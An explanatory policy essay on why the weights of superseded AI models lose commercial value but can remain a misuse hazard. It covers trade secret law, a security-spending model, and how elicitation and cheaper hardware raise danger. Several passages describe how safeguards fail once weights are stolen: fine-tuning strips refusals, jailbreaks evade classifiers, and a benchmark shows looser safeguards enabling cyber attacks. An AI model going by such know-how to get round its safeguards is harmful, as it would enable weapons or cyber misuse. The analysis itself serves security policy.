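# Superseded frontier model weights: lost commercial value and lasting misuse hazard

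## What are superseded model weights, and why guard them at all?

Superseded model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model whose developer has since replaced it with a better one. The developer normally keeps the weights, which earn less as customers move to the newer model. But a thief with a copy could still do everything with it that they could have done on the day the model was released. How strongly and for how long a company should protect the weights depends on both their value to the company and the harm other people could do with them, which need not decline together.

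One example is Claude Opus 4, a language model that the American company Anthropic released in May 2025. It was the first model released under Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stricter about both misuse and theft than those on its earlier models. These protections are meant for models that can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but applied the protections as a precaution because, unlike with the previous model, it could not rule this out.

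Thirteen months later, on 15 June 2026, Anthropic retired Opus 4, after notifying developers on 14 April, according to *Model deprecations*, the company's public list of its models and their end dates. The weights survive, since Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep those of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The same is likely to happen to other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, records that several developers have released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

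### Holding the weights and using the service

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. They also need the architecture, which is the layout of the network, but RAND considers it harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks an attacker might be able to infer it from them.

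The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and sells access through its own service or a partner's. Customers send text to a server and get text back. Many of the protections run on these servers, which the developer or its partner controls. For Opus 4, Anthropic ran separate classifier models that read prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of content related to biological weapons. Slower systems reviewed the traffic afterwards. Anthropic also ran a bounty programme that paid outsiders for finding jailbreaks (prompting tricks that get around the safeguards), and it aimed to reinforce the classifiers against new ones within days to weeks.

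Someone running a copy of the weights on other hardware faces none of this, so they can use the model unwatched for months. This matters because the specialists Anthropic consulted thought that AI would add to the danger mainly through long projects with many repeated exchanges, rather than by supplying a single forbidden fact such as the formula of a nerve agent.

The model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests is one safeguard that stays with the weights when they are copied. It is weak protection against a person who holds the weights, because that person can train the model further on data of their choosing (fine-tuning). Anthropic's own rules require tests in which hired attackers try to extract dangerous help, but the company acknowledges in a footnote that these tests may be difficult or impossible to pass once the weights are out, since fine-tuning would probably remove the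 safeguards easily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that users of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, can trivially disable outside filters and tamper with the model as they like. It adds that few evaluators test models under malicious fine-tuning, and that nobody yet has a rigorous way to estimate the worst case. Good results from safety tests of a model as customers use it are therefore poor evidence of how safe it would be if an attacker had the weights.

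Developers also cannot recall copies of the weights. They can patch or switch off a service they run, but not a file on someone else's disk. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and it cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A legal takedown request may still hinder large-scale use, though it does not delete the copies. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well such a request can work.

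The same properties also have benefits. NTIA notes that a hospital or a bank can run a downloaded model without sharing its data with the developer. This privacy also keeps the developer from seeing misuse. The *Singapore Consensus* credits open weights with spreading power more widely and enabling safety research.

### Superseded, deprecated, retired

People often use "legacy", "deprecated" and "retired" interchangeably, but Anthropic defines them separately for its own models. An active model is fully supported, while a legacy model no longer gets updates. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic advises against using it, names a replacement and sets an end date, with at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. A retired model is no longer available, so requests to it fail.

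"Superseded" describes a model's rank rather than its availability to customers, so it is not on that list. A model is superseded once a better one tops its developer's range, even if customers can still buy the older model. The identifier of Opus 4's successor, Claude Opus 4.1, contains the date 5 August 2025, which suggests that Opus 4 led the Opus line for about three months. It then stayed on sale for another ten. At the time of writing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has been superseded but is still available. Anthropic deprecated it on 30 September 2026 in favour of Sonnet 5.5, and customers can use it until 30 November.

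Even a retired model may still be available. The dates on Anthropic's list apply to the platforms it operates, while Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own schedules and may offer a model after Anthropic has retired it. Anthropic also decided to keep Claude Opus 3 available after its retirement on 5 January 2026, partly because many users and researchers were attached to it.

Anthropic retires models because serving them takes capacity. It says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models, while preserving the weights is a low-cost step. Retirement therefore frees servers but leaves the weights unchanged. It prevents people from misusing the model through the service, but does not reduce the danger from a stolen copy.

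### Levels of protection

A protection tier is a class of assets that must all receive a stated level of security. RAND's report sets out five levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opening | Skilled individuals; capable groups making a moderate effort |
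| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations such a state puts first |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it and costs much more to meet. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Anthropic's ASL-3 is closest to SL3. It covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not state programmes that specifically target the company or insiders who can access the systems that process the weights. Anthropic says its earlier ASL-2 standard addressed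 opportunistic theft, which is closer to SL2.

RAND did not decide which models belong at which security level. It said only that models whose weights are not critical to secure are outside its scope, and that danger to public safety is one reason to consider weights critical. The definitions do not depend on a model's age or price, so a replaced model moves down a level only if someone decides to move it or stops paying attention to its security.

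### Why the two reasons for guarding weights come apart

RAND observes that companies have always had a commercial reason to secure their models, and that possible national security risks have added a second reason, which is to keep the public safe.

In May 2025, Anthropic had both a commercial and a safety motive for guarding the weights of Opus 4. The model was new and the company's most advanced, so a competitor with a copy would have had the product without the expense of developing it. Anthropic also could not rule out that the model would help someone build a weapon. The same controls addressed both concerns, so the company did not have to decide which one justified its spending on security. Access to the weights required a second person's approval, and limits on outgoing data were meant to slow the copying of such a large file enough for someone to notice.

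A better model lowers the commercial value of the one it replaces, even though the old weights stay the same, because that value depends on what else customers can buy. But whether the old model meets the weapons threshold depends on what a person with basic training could accomplish with its help, and a successor does not make it any less helpful.

This is too simple in one respect, because the safety reason is also partly relative. The test in Anthropic's rules is whether a model greatly increases the ability to cause catastrophe compared with other available tools. If an equally capable model is free to download, stealing the old one adds little to what attackers could already do (its marginal risk is low), and the case for guarding it weakens. But an old model loses commercial value when customers get something better, while its misuse hazard falls, if at all, when attackers get something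 as good. A new closed-weight model behind strong safeguards can replace the old one for customers without giving attackers an equivalent, so the old model can be worth little and still be dangerous.

A commercial reason to guard old weights also remains. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's five-level scheme to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, which can give a company a lasting advantage. If old weights reveal design choices that the successor still uses, a rival could learn from them. That is a reason to keep the weights private for a while, though probably a weaker one than protecting a current product.

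A developer stands to lose sales if a new model is stolen, but most of the possible damage from the theft of an old one falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers currently bear only some of the potential losses from the risks their systems pose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to weigh an asset's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it, and the same approach can be applied to model weights. A company that counts only its own losses will spend less on protecting a model as the model's earnings fall, which is sensible from the company's point of view.

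Developers can also have sound grounds for relaxing protection, such as new evidence about what a model can do. When Anthropic announced ASL-3, it reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections on Opus 4 if further testing put the model below the threshold. Age alone doesn't justify a downgrade, because a drop in a model's earnings doesn't indicate how much harm it could cause.

### Release and theft

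Old weights can get out because the developer publishes them, or because someone steals them after protection has slackened.

A developer chooses when to publish a model's weights, so it can test the model beforehand, consult others and hold back a model that looks too dangerous. Publication gives everyone the weights at once, including the researchers who, as Anthropic acknowledges, lose access when a model retires. It also can't be undone. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, so it wants the decision to publish to depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access.

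Theft involves no such decision, and the developer may not learn of it. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Security can also slacken unnoticed before a theft, as when staff move to the new model or a copy made for a past experiment stays on a machine that nobody watches. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among its 38 routes of attack and warns that such a copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. At first only the thief has the weights, so the public faces the danger without the research or private uses that a release would have brought. It is hard to say how often this happens to old models. The leaks that RAND cites involved leading models of their day, and the concern about neglected models rests mainly on the incentives just described.

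## How fast does a replaced model lose commercial value, and what happens to the will to protect it?

A developer has more incentive to neglect an old model as the model loses value to it. How fast the model loses value depends on how value is measured, because a model can stop being the best on the market within weeks and still sell for another year.

### How long a model stays the best

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into a single figure. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* uses the same index and reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February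 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. On LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, the average top model kept first place for about 35 days and fell out of the top ten after around seven months, if AIgazine's *AI Models Are Losing Their Crown After Just 35 Days* relays LMArena's analysis correctly.

A developer that loses first place may not lose many customers, since the new leader may be only slightly better. Revenue is a more direct measure of a model's commercial value. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) used press reports on OpenAI's finances to estimate what GPT-5 earned as the company's main model, from its release on 7 August 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. In those four months, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to serve its users, leaving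 a gross profit of around $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, so the model didn't earn back even that much in its time as the main model. Sevilla and colleagues attribute its short run to competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably passed the GPT-5 base model within three months. They compare leading models to infrastructure that depreciates rapidly, so that the owner must get the value out before a rival or a successor makes it obsolete.

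The $6 billion estimate is less informative about what happens after a model is replaced. It covers everything OpenAI sold in the period, including the older GPT-4o, because the team had only company-wide figures. It also stops when GPT-5.2 appears, so it leaves out anything GPT-5 earned later. Developers can see how their own models do after replacement. Anthropic, for example, lets each customer export its usage broken down by model, so the company must know how much its customers use the old ones.

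### The falling price of a fixed capability

An old model also competes with cheaper models that do the same work. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a median factor of 50 a year. At a steady rate, the price would halve about every two months, and after a year a customer who needed only what the old model could do would find it elsewhere for 2% of the original price. Some competitors are open-weight models, which have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

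Dubach reports that Qwen 3.5-35B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, matches Claude Sonnet 4.5 on selected benchmarks and costs $0.10 per million input tokens, against $3.00 for Sonnet 4.5. If customers cared only about those benchmarks, few would pay thirty times as much. Sonnet 4.5 remained on sale, which suggests that some customers had other reasons to stay, such as better results on their own work or the trouble of switching.

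These are prices per token, but customers want finished tasks. The price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, and a model that reasons at length before answering may use many times more than one that doesn't. If Qwen needed ten times as many tokens as Sonnet 4.5 for the same job (an invented figure), its thirtyfold price advantage would shrink to threefold. Failed attempts and the time people spend spotting them also add to the cost. A newer model's price advantage can also be larger per task than per token, if it gets right at the first attempt what took the old one several. A fiftyfold yearly fall in the price of reaching a given test score is therefore a poor guide to how fast an old model's earnings fall.

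Overall spending hasn't fallen as capability has become cheaper. Dubach estimates that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on running its models in 2025, four times the previous year's figure, while OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%. More customers, longer answers or both could explain the rise in spending, so the total doesn't show how the price of a typical task changed.

### How long old models stay on sale

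Readers can work out service lives from Anthropic's list of models. Most model identifiers contain a date close to the model's release, and the list gives the date the company withdrew the model or plans to withdraw it.

| Claude model | Date in identifier | Retirement date | Service life (months, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3 | 29 February 2024 | 21 July 2025 | 17 |
| Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
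| Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Sonnet 3.5 (first version) | 20 June 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 16 |
| Sonnet 3.5 (second version) | 22 October 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 12 |
| Haiku 3.5 | 22 October 2024 | 19 February 2026 | 16 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Sonnet 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
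| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 (planned) | 14 |

All of these models stayed in service for at least a year. Those from the first half of 2024 lasted 16 to 25 months and the later ones 12 to 16. Service lives have therefore shortened, though the sample is only eleven models from one company. Haiku 3, from the smallest and cheapest line, lasted the longest, which makes sense if the company retires models mainly to free servers, because a small model uses fewer.

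Retirement depends on whether the same servers would earn more running something else, so a model can be retired while customers still pay enough to cover its costs. On the day it retires, its direct income on Anthropic's own platforms drops to zero, and any reason Anthropic still has to guard the weights must come from something other than that income.

### What the weights are still worth

A replaced model could still earn money if it returned to service. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, though its list doesn't set a date or say in what form. Customers who built products around a model's particular behaviour might pay for access. Anthropic could still bring the model back from its stored weights if a thief copied them, and the copy would hurt sales mainly if someone used it to offer a rival service.

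A rival could also infer much of the network's layout from the weights. The weights don't record the training data or methods, although a skilled rival might work out some of this by studying the model's behaviour. This information matters more when the successor shares more of the old model's design. *Abandoning Trade Secrets* (2021), a law review article by Hrdy and Lemley, makes the same point about products in general. Secrets from last year's product can help a competitor copy that product or develop an equivalent of the current one, but after several generations they may no longer help with either.

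A rival could also use old weights for distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities without the same investment. Customers of a service can do this too, but the provider can limit how much they query the model and may hide the probabilities behind each answer. Someone with the weights faces neither restriction. An old model is less attractive for distillation once better ones are available, and a rival with access to a good open-weight model would have little reason to steal the old one.

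### Trade secret law and obsolete information

Under American trade secret law, whether old information still merits protection does not depend on its danger to the public. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) requires the owner to have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have "independent economic value, actual or potential", because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot easily find it out by proper means. The definition covers technical information in electronic form, including programs and codes, so it plausibly covers model weights.

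Hrdy and Lemley think that a trade secret can end without anyone revealing it, contrary to what many lawyers assume, because the owner must keep getting economic value from the secrecy. In their view, a company can "abandon" a secret by, for example, leaving the market or replacing the product with newer versions until the old secret no longer gives it an advantage.

In *Fox Sports Net North, LLC v. Minnesota Twins Partnership* (2003), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that obsolete information has no economic value and can't support a trade secret claim. Kevin Cattoor had run a sports channel and later joined the Minnesota Twins, a baseball team. Fox, which bought the channel after he left, accused him and the team of misusing its secrets. The court rejected the claim. Fox had signed further broadcasting agreements since he left, so his knowledge of its finances was out of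 date. The court also refused to protect the agreements he had seen at the channel, because the channel hadn't marked them as confidential.

But a product's trade secrets can keep their value after a new generation arrives. In *Dow Corning Corporation et al v. Xiao et al*, a case in the Eastern District of Michigan, Dow Corning accused a chemist and his companies of using secrets about its first-generation chemical reactors to win contracts worth millions of dollars. The defendants asked for the designs of the later generations, hoping to show that these had made the first worthless. The judge refused in 2012. He pointed out that Apple sold several generations of the iPhone at the same time, and that the arrival of the iPhone 4S didn't deprive the iPhone 4's secrets of value. He thought the decisive question was whether some firm was willing to pay for the old technology during the period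 in dispute. He was ruling only on which documents Dow Corning had to hand over, so he didn't decide whether its information qualified as trade secrets.

Hrdy and Lemley contrast this with *MicroStrategy v. Business Objects*, which had the opposite outcome. The court found that a document about MicroStrategy's competitive strategy was a valuable trade secret and ordered Business Objects not to use it. Nearly five years later, the same court held that the document had no value left. The document was about nine years old, and MicroStrategy hadn't sold the products it covered for at least seven years.

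Another of their examples, *Taylor v. Babbitt*, is harder to reconcile with the Dow Corning ruling. Aircraft enthusiasts wanted the government's copies of design papers from the 1930s to restore a Fairchild F-45. Although they had a use for the papers, the court found that the papers no longer had commercial value, because the manufacturer had left the business and showed no intention of returning. If a buyer's willingness to pay is the test, as in Dow Corning, the papers might have qualified as commercially valuable. Hrdy and Lemley say that courts lack a clear framework for such questions.

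A superseded model that customers can still buy resembles the older iPhone, and its weights would probably pass the test. A retired model is a less clear case. If an owner wasn't getting value from a secret when someone took it, Hrdy and Lemley would require the owner to prove either an intention to resume in the reasonably foreseeable future or some other competitive advantage. A developer's hope of bringing a model back "at some point" might not satisfy that, though design features shared with its current models might. In practice, many courts require less. They infer value from what the information cost to develop, the owner's efforts to keep it secret, or the fact that the defendant wanted it. Weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to train would usually pass on those grounds.

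The reasonable-measures condition gives a company some reason to keep old weights secure. The Eighth Circuit case *AvidAir Helicopter Supply, Inc. v. Rolls-Royce Corp* (2011) concerned information on repairing and overhauling helicopter engines. According to *Not the Cadillac of Trade Secrets but Still Deserving of Protection*, an account of the case by the law firm Sunstein, versions of the repair manual from before Rolls-Royce tightened its safeguards didn't qualify as trade secrets. The later version did, even though AvidAir argued that it contained no engineering advance. A developer that stops securing a retired model could likewise lose the right to sue someone who takes it.

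This is only an incentive, and it disappears if the developer no longer cares about suing. The federal definition doesn't require anyone to protect a secret, and it doesn't cover weights that are dangerous but have no economic value, although breaking into a company's computers would still be a crime under other laws. Hrdy and Lemley welcome the possibility that employees could take abandoned secrets elsewhere and develop them, since this gives unused inventions another chance. That is a good argument for most technology but a poor one for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because the public has an interest in keeping it secret even after the owner no longer does. Hrdy and Lemley acknowledge that employment contracts might still bind the employees.

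### How much a company should spend on security

Every organisation has to decide how much to invest in cybersecurity, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) points out. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting researchers at the University of Maryland, published the classic model of this decision. It treats security like any other investment and compares its cost with the loss it prevents.

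Suppose a company would lose an amount L if someone stole its weights, and that without further spending the probability of theft is v. The company spends z on security, which lowers the probability to S(z, v). The expected loss it avoids is the fall in probability multiplied by L, so the net benefit of the spending is

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z.

The company chooses the z that makes this as large as possible. To get a number, one needs a formula for S. A simple choice is S = v/(az + 1), where a stands for how effective each unit of spending is. The probability falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and never reaches zero. The best point is where one more dollar of security prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. With this formula, an extra dollar prevents vLa/(az + 1)² dollars of loss. Setting that equal to 1 and solving for z gives

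z* = (√(vLa) − 1)/a.

If vLa is 1 or less, the best amount is zero.

In this hypothetical example, all amounts are in millions of dollars, with v = 0.1 and a = 1. Theft of the weights would cost the company 10,000 while the model is new and 100 once it is old. It would cost outsiders a further 5,000 in either case, because people could do the same harm with the weights.

| Situation | Loss counted | Best spend | Chance of theft | Expected harm to outsiders |
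|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, company's loss only | 10,000 | 31 | 0.3% | 16 |
| New model, all losses | 15,000 | 38 | 0.3% | 13 |
| Old model, company's loss only | 100 | 2 | 3.2% | 158 |
| Old model, all losses | 5,100 | 22 | 0.4% | 22 |

While the model is new, the company spends about 31 protecting it for its own reasons, close to the 38 that would be best if it counted everyone's losses. Outsiders therefore get most of the protection they need without anyone planning for it. When the model is old, the company cuts its spending to about 2, although 22 would be justified. The chance of theft and the expected harm to outsiders both rise tenfold. Spending the extra 19 or so would reduce total expected losses by about 139, but nearly all of that benefit would go to other people, so a company that counts only its own losses has no reason to pay for it.

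In this example, the private loss falls by a factor of 100, but the best amount to spend falls by a factor of only about 14 because spending follows the square root of the loss. But with these values of v and a, the company should spend nothing once its private loss drops to 10.

### What the model leaves out

The example depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well, especially the probability of theft and how much each dollar reduces it. The basic model also assumes that v stays fixed, but v might fall with age because thieves looking for a product to sell would lose interest in old weights. Thieves who wanted the weights for an attack might not lose interest, and they might target old weights if they learned that these were easier to steal. The basic model leaves out attackers who respond to what the defender does. It also lets a company vary its spending smoothly, whereas real security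 standards come in steps, and a company just below a step may have to spend a lot to reach it.

The economic model's largest omission for old weights is probably shared equipment, since it treats each asset as having its own security budget. A developer has to protect its newest model anyway, and storing old weights on the same guarded system adds little cost. Offline storage can also be cheap. A company might then protect old weights well at a private loss of 100, because good protection would cost far less than 22. The prediction of neglect applies more to copies outside the main system, or to controls that need regular staff time.

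Gordon and Loeb's original model covers a single decision and doesn't follow security equipment over time. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) extends it to include the equipment's depreciation rate and the company's expected return on investment. It finds that, on balance, security costs less over time than the original model implies. This supports somewhat higher spending in general but gives the company no reason to count harm to outsiders.

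Gordon and Loeb later took up that problem in a paper included in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015). The paper adapts the model to externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside the company, and examines how they change the most a firm should spend from society's point of view. The table rows that count all losses use a simple form of this idea by adding outsiders' losses to L.

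### Do companies behave this way?

The model predicts that a company will give little weight to harm it doesn't have to pay for. Gordon and colleagues tested this in a project for the US Department of Homeland Security by interviewing senior executives who make cybersecurity decisions. The executives thought about risk mainly in terms of expected loss, as the model assumes, and gave little if any consideration to externalities. The interviews support the premise that companies base security on their own losses, but they don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI does. They weren't about AI developers, some of which publicly commit themselves to protecting people from their models.

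The same project included case studies of four companies that suffered major breaches: the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus, the security firm RSA and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Breaches often cut earnings sharply in the year they happened, but usually had no significant long-term effect on measures such as the share price. If that held for AI developers, fear of lasting financial damage would be a weak reason to guard old weights. But major breaches also often led to changes among senior executives, so a manager may worry about a theft more than the company's expected loss would suggest. Press coverage of a theft might also be nearly as bad for an old model as for a new one. The companies raised their security spending significantly after a breach, which fits a habit of spending on prevention only after something goes wrong. This habit is a problem for weights because spending more after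 a theft can't bring back the copies.

A rule that forces companies to spend more on old models could also backfire. Gordon and colleagues show that if a firm has a fixed security budget and already divides it well, rules that make it shift money between security measures will lower its overall security. A developer might then have to take staff away from protecting current weights to guard retired ones. The result changes if the budget can grow, and the executives in the survey said cost sharing, grants and tax incentives would do most to make them spend more.

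A direct test of the prediction would compare how a company protects its old and new models, measured by how many people can access the weights, how many copies exist, and how quickly the company fixes faults in the systems that hold them. Neither the interviews nor the case studies include this comparison. In its list of retired models, Anthropic promises to preserve the weights long term but doesn't say how it guards them, so the list is not evidence either way.

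## Does the danger of misuse fade with age?

The worked example above assumed that a theft would do outsiders the same amount of harm whatever the model's age. Neglecting old weights matters little if that harm actually falls quickly, but if it holds steady or rises, a company that cuts security as a model ages leaves the public more exposed each year. The weights stay the same, so any change in the danger must come from the people who hold copies, the tools and computers they use, and the defences they face.

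### The factors behind the hazard

The expected yearly harm from a leaked model is roughly

H = N × u × r × D.

N is the number of harmful attempts each year by people who hold the weights and can run them. The second factor, u, is the chance that the model's help turns a failure into a success, given the defences in place when the model came out. The third, r, is the share of those extra successes that today's defences would still let through, so it starts at 1 and falls as defences improve. D is the average damage per success.

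In this invented example, each factor equals 1 on the day of the leak, and two years have passed since then.

| Factor | Attacks on software | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| N (attempts) | 3 | 3 |
| u (help from the model) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| r (share that defences let through) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| D (damage per success) | 1 | 1 |
| H (expected harm) | 0.45 | 3.6 |

The same weights have become less than half as dangerous in one domain and more than three times as dangerous in the other. If defences had not changed, the harm in both would have grown by a factor of 4.5. Defences would therefore have to stop about 78% of the attacks that would once have succeeded to keep the danger from rising.

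The factors affect one another, although multiplying them implies that they are independent. A defence that blocks a whole kind of attack makes cleverer uses of the model for that attack pointless. Attackers also pick the weakest targets, so an average r overstates how well defences work. If attackers can get equally good help from a model that is free to download, u is close to zero for the stolen one.

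### How many people can run the model

At first, a thief is the only outsider with the weights. The number of outsiders able to use them grows if the copy spreads and as computing gets cheaper.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how cheaper computing spreads AI capabilities. A developer invests i dollars, which buy an amount of computing b = f_h(i), where f_h depends on the hardware of the day. Training with that much computing produces a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the algorithms of the day. Combining the two gives

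p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Hardware and algorithms both improve, so a given level of performance costs less to reach each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. A given investment also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. A large developer therefore reaches a dangerous capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals. By then the large developer has usually moved further ahead.

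This model covers the cost of training, which a thief doesn't pay. A thief gains a capability years before they could have afforded to train it, and running the stolen model then gets cheaper as hardware does. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubled about every two years. At that rate, equipment that costs $200,000 today would cost $50,000 in four years.

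Running costs were never the main obstacle for someone who only wants advice, since a million tokens cost under $5 by RAND's figure. Cheaper hardware matters more for attacks in which a model must read enormous amounts of material, such as searching many programs for flaws. It also makes misuse easier to hide, because a model that now needs a commercial data centre, whose owner can respond to a takedown request, may later fit on private equipment.

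Age can even make a model more attractive to people who want to misuse it, as happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The American company Runway published the weights in October 2022, and an ordinary gaming computer could run them. Stable Diffusion 2.0 followed about a month later, but its developers had tried to filter sexual images out of the training data, which made it less useful than the original for creating abusive images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse material in the public dataset that supplied the older model's training images. It advised sites to stop distributing versions without safeguards. Runway removed the model from its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in August 2024. By then people had been copying it for almost two years, and another account on the same site offered it again, so those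 already misusing it could continue.

### How much people can get out of it

Elicitation means getting the most out of fixed weights through prompting, tools, further training or more computing at run time. These techniques improve after a model's release, so u can rise while the weights stay the same.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with a new technique, and would have needed C′ to reach the same score through training alone, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a small language model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was more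 than 20.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
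| Organising copies of the model into an agent | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |

Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For GPT-4, which they estimated took about $50 million of computing to train, those shares come to $500,000 and $5,000. Many more people can afford those amounts than can afford to train a leading model.

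The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers tend to publish results on the tests where their technique does best. For a maths model called Minerva, one estimation method gave a gain of 1.2 million, and the team warned that estimates this high probably meant the method had failed. A gain in arithmetic is also poor evidence of a gain in other tasks, such as planning laboratory work.

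It is unclear how much room for improvement newer models have. Developers now train step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their products, so a stolen 2026 model would already have those gains. The old models with the most left to gain from the 2023 techniques are probably also the weakest. Davidson and colleagues expected some techniques, such as taking a majority vote among many answers, to give one-time gains, but they expected agents and tool use to keep improving. They suggested a "safety buffer", in which protections start at a capability level below the one found to be dangerous in tests. A developer whose model tested just below the threshold at release can't assume that it would get the same result three years later.

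A more recent test shows how much results from the same weights can vary with the safeguards applied. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of the ten challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the public version's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded under the looser safeguards that Anthropic gives vetted defenders. Under the safeguards for vetted teams that test security by simulating attacks, no attempts were blocked and 34 succeeded. Ten challenges is a small sample, but the model was the same throughout, so the public version's score of zero would be a bad guide to what someone with a stolen copy could do.

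Old weights may also help attackers study a successor that shares much of the same design.

### Adapting before the capability spreads

If a capability will eventually reach attackers, defenders can prepare before it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". In the formula above, this means lowering r or D while N and u stay the same. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in the paper that controlling which systems people build and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also block beneficial uses.

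In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes tracking or controlling whichever systems are most advanced at the time from restricting a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. She thinks the second aim gets harder every year, because a capability that once required a leading computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Enforcing the restriction would mean monitoring more and more people, and it would become less effective over time.

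Toner proposes treating the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the newest models' abilities into defensive software. Her suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. Some of these measures lower the chance that an attack succeeds, while others, such as plans for recovering from a large cyberattack, limit the damage. She offers them as examples and says she isn't an expert in either field.

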